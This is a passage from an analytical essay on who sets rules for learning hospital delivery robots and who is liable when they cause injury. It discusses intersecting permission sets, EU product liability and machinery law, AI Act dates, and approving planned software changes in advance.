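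| Bystander, such as a patient or visitor | They bear the risk without having chosen it | They cannot speak for everyone else in the building |
| State | It can bind all the others and answers to voters | It works slowly and in general terms |

These are mostly good reasons for letting each party forbid things. They are weaker reasons for letting one party permit something that another has forbidden. That suggests a simple way to combine the rules, in which the robot may take an action only if it appears in every party's permitted set:

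P = P_state ∩ P_manufacturer ∩ P_owner ∩ P_operator

Suppose the law allows a robot in the blocked corridor to push, take a detour, wait or ask for help. If the manufacturer rules out pushing, the hospital closes the detour and the nurse forbids waiting, the robot can only ask for help. A bystander could add a temporary ban, such as "don't touch me".

The formula works for bans but not for commands. If the manufacturer requires the robot to stop when it is unsure and the hospital requires it to keep the doorway clear, a robot that becomes unsure in the doorway cannot obey both. The manufacturer could avoid most of these conflicts by changing its rule to "go to a safe place, then stop" and letting each hospital mark the safe places on the map. A robot whose sensors have failed should still stop where it is, because moving among patients without working sensors is usually worse than blocking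 a doorway. The hospital needs to know about this exception before it buys the robot.

A second conflict arises when the hospital wants to allow more than the manufacturer does. It might want robots to push empty beds at night after a porter has checked them. The hospital knows its own beds, but the manufacturer may have to pay if a patient is hurt. The manufacturer's ban should therefore stand until it has tested the robots pushing those beds. If the hospital changes the software itself, it should also take on the responsibility.

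Anyone in the corridor should be able to stop a hospital robot, just as anyone can press the emergency stop on an escalator, but a visitor should not be able to send it through another ward. If somebody keeps stopping a robot that is carrying urgent medicine, the robot should call the staff rather than learn to ignore people.

The Austin school district had local knowledge but no authority over Waymo's cars. When Waymo refused to stop driving at school-bus times, the district could not force it to, because Texas law lets only the state regulate driverless cars. California's regulators, by contrast, could order Waymo's cars off the freeways.

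### One global rule set or local rules above a minimum

The best argument for a single global rule set is that engineers can test it. If each hospital could switch 20 local rules on or off, there would be more than a million (2²⁰) combinations, too many for any company to test. A global set also gives patients in a small hospital the same protection as those in a hospital with its own robot engineers.

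However, much of what a robot needs to know is local. The manufacturer could not have guessed that emergency trolleys use the east doorway, and a global ban on waiting in any doorway that trolleys might use would leave robots with few places to wait. A mistaken local rule also causes harm in only one building rather than in all of them.

Letting hospitals add restrictions to a common minimum, but not loosen it, keeps most of both advantages. If every action in the global set is safe in a given situation, removing some does not make the others unsafe in that situation, so engineers don't have to search a million combinations for newly permitted dangers. They do have to check for side effects, because closing one corridor sends more robots down another, and closing too many leaves a robot with only its default action. Software can check a map for dead ends each time a hospital adds a rule.

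States write some of the minimum rules, such as China's draft rule requiring confirmation before intimate contact. Private standards bodies write much of the rest, and in *Robots, standards and the law*, Fosch Villaronga and Golia describe the resulting rivalry between private standards and public policymaking. Although a standard is not a law, the EU presumes that a machine built to a recognised "harmonised" standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The committees that write these standards therefore have considerable power over what counts as safe, but patients and visitors have little part in their work.

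The committee that writes a safety standard decides which robots it covers. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation around it. The revision brings in guidance on robots that work beside people, makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and adds cybersecurity. It excludes healthcare uses and service robots in places open to the public, so it covers a fenced factory arm, but other standards have to cover the hospital's delivery robot.

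### One injury traced through the chain

Suppose a fleet serves two hospitals. At the first, robot A finds an empty bed in its way at night, and a temporary porter tells it to push the bed aside, which it does safely. The company that runs the shared store trains a new policy on this correction and 9,999 others, then tests and releases it. At the second hospital, robot B downloads the policy, comes to a bed with a patient under the blanket and pushes it, pulling the drip out of her arm.

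Everyone involved has a reasonable defence. Robot A's record was accurate. The porter was right about the bed in front of him. The company ran its tests, but the fault was too rare to show up in them. The second hospital installed the update as instructed. In an ordinary negligence claim, the patient would have to show that somebody was careless and that this caused her injury, and she may be unable to show either.

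Causation is especially difficult with a trained policy, because 10,000 corrections shaped the same weights. Engineers could train the policy again without the porter's correction and see whether it still pushes the bed. But training involves chance, so they would have to do it many times. Suppose they trained 100 policies with the correction and 100 without it, and 60 of the first group pushed the occupied bed, compared with 45 of the second. If the correction never prevents a push, the share of pushes that depended on it is about:

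(60 − 45) / 60 = 25%

If a court asked whether the correction more likely than not caused the injury, it would have to say no. The same might be true of every other correction in the training data, in which case the patient could not prove that any single correction caused the injury.

Good records would not remove this problem, but they would narrow it down:

| Step | What to record | What it could show |
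|---|---|---|
| Robot A's experience | The trajectory, its outcome and the robot's signature | Whether the bed was really empty |
| The porter's correction | Who gave it, with what authority, and where it was meant to apply | Whether "push it" meant this bed or any bed |
| The training run | The list of records used, the program version, the test results and who approved the release | Whether the company widened the lesson or ignored a warning |
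| The release | Which robots received the policy and when | Whether other robots were at risk |
| Robot B's action | What it observed, any cases it retrieved, its permitted set, the action values and the policy version | Whether it misjudged the bed or had no rule against pushing |

The last row matters most. If robot B classified the bed as empty, its perception failed. If it recognised the patient and pushed anyway, somebody failed to give it the rule or to enforce that rule. Different companies may be responsible for these two failures.

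Keeping all this conflicts with deleting video of patients. A store can delete a recording but keep its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. An investigator can use the fingerprint to confirm that a surviving copy is the one used in training, but nobody can rebuild the video from it. Because an investigator could trace a deleted recording but be unable to watch it, the store should keep video from any incident that caused harm and strictly limit who can see it.

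### Compensation without proof of fault

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) would help the patient considerably, because she would not have to prove that anyone was careless. She would still have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

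The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive. A later update might bring one of them under the new rules if it changes the robot substantially, because the new directive treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied when the modification is made.

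Several provisions are relevant to robot fleets that learn. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn after sale, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, even if the robot learned it by itself. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software, updates or connected services within their control.

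The shared store would probably count as a "related service" under the directive, meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The directive's example is live traffic data for a navigation system. Information alone is not a product, so a written entry such as "push the bed" probably would not count as one. But the service that finds the entry and sends it to a robot could still be a defective component.

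| Party | Likely position if robot B is defective |
|---|---|
| Robot's manufacturer | Liable, if it supplied the new policy or authorised the company that did |
| Company running the store | Also liable if its policy or service made the robot defective and the manufacturer had authorised the connection |
| Porter | Outside the directive, though national law may allow a claim against him |
| Second hospital | Outside the directive unless it substantially modified the robot or otherwise counts as a manufacturer, but possibly liable for carelessness under national law |

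The patient could claim the full amount from either company, and the companies could then argue about how to divide it. The porter's part in the accident would not reduce the amount. A contract between the hospital and the manufacturer could not limit her claim either.

She would also get help with evidence. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the companies to disclose the evidence they have, and it must presume that the robot was defective if they refuse. If the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. This largely deals with the problem of the 10,000 corrections, because she can argue that the policy was defective without identifying which corrections caused the defect.

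Under the directive, releasing an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so a company can correct its robots without admitting liability. A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, although member states may remove this defence. The defence would be hard to use if the shared store already held a recording of another robot making the same mistake.

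However, the directive compensates only people, not organisations, so it would not pay for the hospital's damaged bed. Nor does it make anyone liable for a breach of privacy. A claim over the robot normally expires ten years after the robot reached the market, and an ordinary update does not restart that period. If an update introduced a defect at the end of the ninth year, a patient would have only about a year to start proceedings over the robot itself. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so claims against the porter or the hospital still depend on each country's law.

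### Safety rules for machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements that a robot must meet before it can be sold, while liability law deals with injuries after they happen. According to the compliance firm IBF Solutions, a correction published in July 2023 moved the regulation's starting date from 14 January 2027 to 20 January. Until then, a directive from 2006 applies.

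The manufacturer of a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must consider how the machine will behave after it reaches the market. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by the farm machinery trade association CEMA, explains that this covers both the machine's tasks and the space it moves in. The regulation's annex also requires the control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. These requirements are close to the proposal's permitted set, at least for limits that engineers can measure.

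The annex also requires software that performs a safety function to record data on its decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep this data for a year. Logs of safety software versions must cover five years. But under the liability directive, an injured person has three years to begin a claim, counted from when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. A company that kept decision data for only the required year could have deleted robot B's record before the patient began a claim.

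The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess before sale, including safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. A manufacturer could probably avoid assessment under this category by using a fixed laser scanner to prevent collisions and letting the learning policy choose routes and actions, as long as the policy has no safety function. A fixed scanner is good engineering, but it would not stop robot B from deliberately pushing a bed it had classified as empty.

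The meaning of "self-evolving" is also unclear. Intertek (2025), a certification company, notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition and argues that the term covers far more than many technologists might assume. Robot B's weights do not change while it works, only when it downloads a new policy that the company has trained. An engineer might call each version fixed, but a patient who met the robot in March and again in June would reasonably say that it had evolved.

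The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, but legislators have postponed them and changed how they reach robots. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets these dates:

| What the rules cover | New date |
|---|---|
| AI in uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |
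| High-risk AI in machinery, through additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The third row is the most relevant to the delivery robot. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. This should spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules, but the detailed AI requirements may arrive more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

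While the change was still a proposal, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear. It said they should also consider the latest science and technology to reduce their exposure to liability.

### Why a weekly robot is hard to approve

Traditional approval assumes that the product on sale is the one the assessor examined. If an assessment takes 12 weeks and the fleet receives a new control policy every week, the certificate will describe a version that is already 12 weeks old. More broadly, Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) argue in *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance* that the gap between the speeds of policymaking and technological change is growing, especially in robotics.

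Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the EU's Machinery Regulation now defines "substantial modification" and requires those who modify machinery to assess the risk. To be substantial, a physical or digital modification must be one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. It must also create a new hazard or increase a risk to the point where the machine needs further protective measures.

The AI Act draws a similar line, requiring a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Systems already on the market before the new dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. These rules give companies a reason to describe every update as minor, but minor updates can add up to a very different robot. If each of 52 weekly updates increased the risk of injury by 1%, no single update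 would look substantial, but the risk at the end of the year would be 1.01⁵², or about 1.68, times the original.

The United States relies more on correcting defects after sale, at least for vehicles. Carmakers certify their own cars and need no federal approval before selling them. If a company or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the company must notify owners and fix it free of charge. The fix can be a software update, as in Waymo's recalls. This system suits products that change often, because nobody has to approve each version, but companies and regulators usually act only after something has gone wrong. It doesn't cover hospital robots. Much of the responsibility for those would fall on the hospital as an employer under general workplace safety law, since the federal workplace regulator has no specific standard for robots.

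China uses an intermediate system for connected cars. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a notice requiring companies to file software updates with the government before sending them out. Some changes need more than filing, including those that alter the technical details on which the vehicle's approval was based. This lets the government track what each company is changing without examining every update in depth. A similar register would suit hospital robots and give accident investigators an independent list of software versions.

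### Approving a range of changes in advance

Another solution is to approve a plan for changing the robot along with the robot itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices, under a power Congress gave it in December 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, changes that follow it don't need a new application. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out at the first assessment.

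The delivery robot is probably not a medical device, but a plan for it could work in much the same way:

| Proposed change | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|
| A new route through corridors already on the map | Allowed after automatic checks |
| Better recognition of occupied beds | Allowed if the new version misses no more patients than the originally approved one |
| A higher top speed | New assessment |
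| Permission to push empty beds | New assessment |

The comparison in the second row has to be with the original version, because comparing each policy only with last week's would allow the slow increase in risk described above. The assessor should also keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly. A company that uses the same tests every week will eventually select policies that do well on those tests but not necessarily in corridors.

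A manufacturer has a legal reason to write a plan too broadly. Under both the Machinery Regulation and the liability directive, a change that the manufacturer foresaw may not count as substantial, and a plan to "improve navigation" could cover almost anything. Such a plan could let the company avoid a new safety assessment, though it would not free the company from liability for a defective update. The assessor should therefore reject any plan that doesn't set measurable limits.

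It is not yet clear how this option will work for machinery. The 2026 regulation lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over. The list omits the provision on changes set out in advance but includes the duty to have a quality management system, which covers procedures for handling modifications. The Machinery Regulation's own exception for planned changes may be enough, but manufacturers would benefit from a clear procedure.

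Advance approval works best if engineers divide the robot's software in two. The part that restricts the robot to permitted actions should change rarely and go through a full assessment whenever it does. The part that chooses among those actions can then change every week within the plan. If the restricting part cannot distinguish an occupied bed from an empty one, the approved rule should be that the robot never pushes beds.

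### How far the eighth premise holds

The proposal assumes that someone legitimately sets the rules and answers for the results. EU law will soon deal reasonably well with liability for injuries. The manufacturer will usually have to pay if a defective robot injures someone, even if the lesson came from a stranger in another hospital. The main weakness is that short retention periods could leave a patient and the court with little evidence. Liability is less certain for older robots, for purely financial losses and in countries with different rules.

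Who sets the rules is much less settled. Safety law sets minimum requirements, and contracts between the manufacturer, the hospital and the company running the store will decide most of the rest. Patients are not parties to those contracts, but a hospital could give them some influence by putting patient representatives on the committee that approves local rules and by publishing the rules in a form that visitors can read. Before the robot makes its first delivery, the hospital should also decide whose instructions take priority, because a nurse and a porter who disagree beside a blocked bed will need to resolve it quickly.
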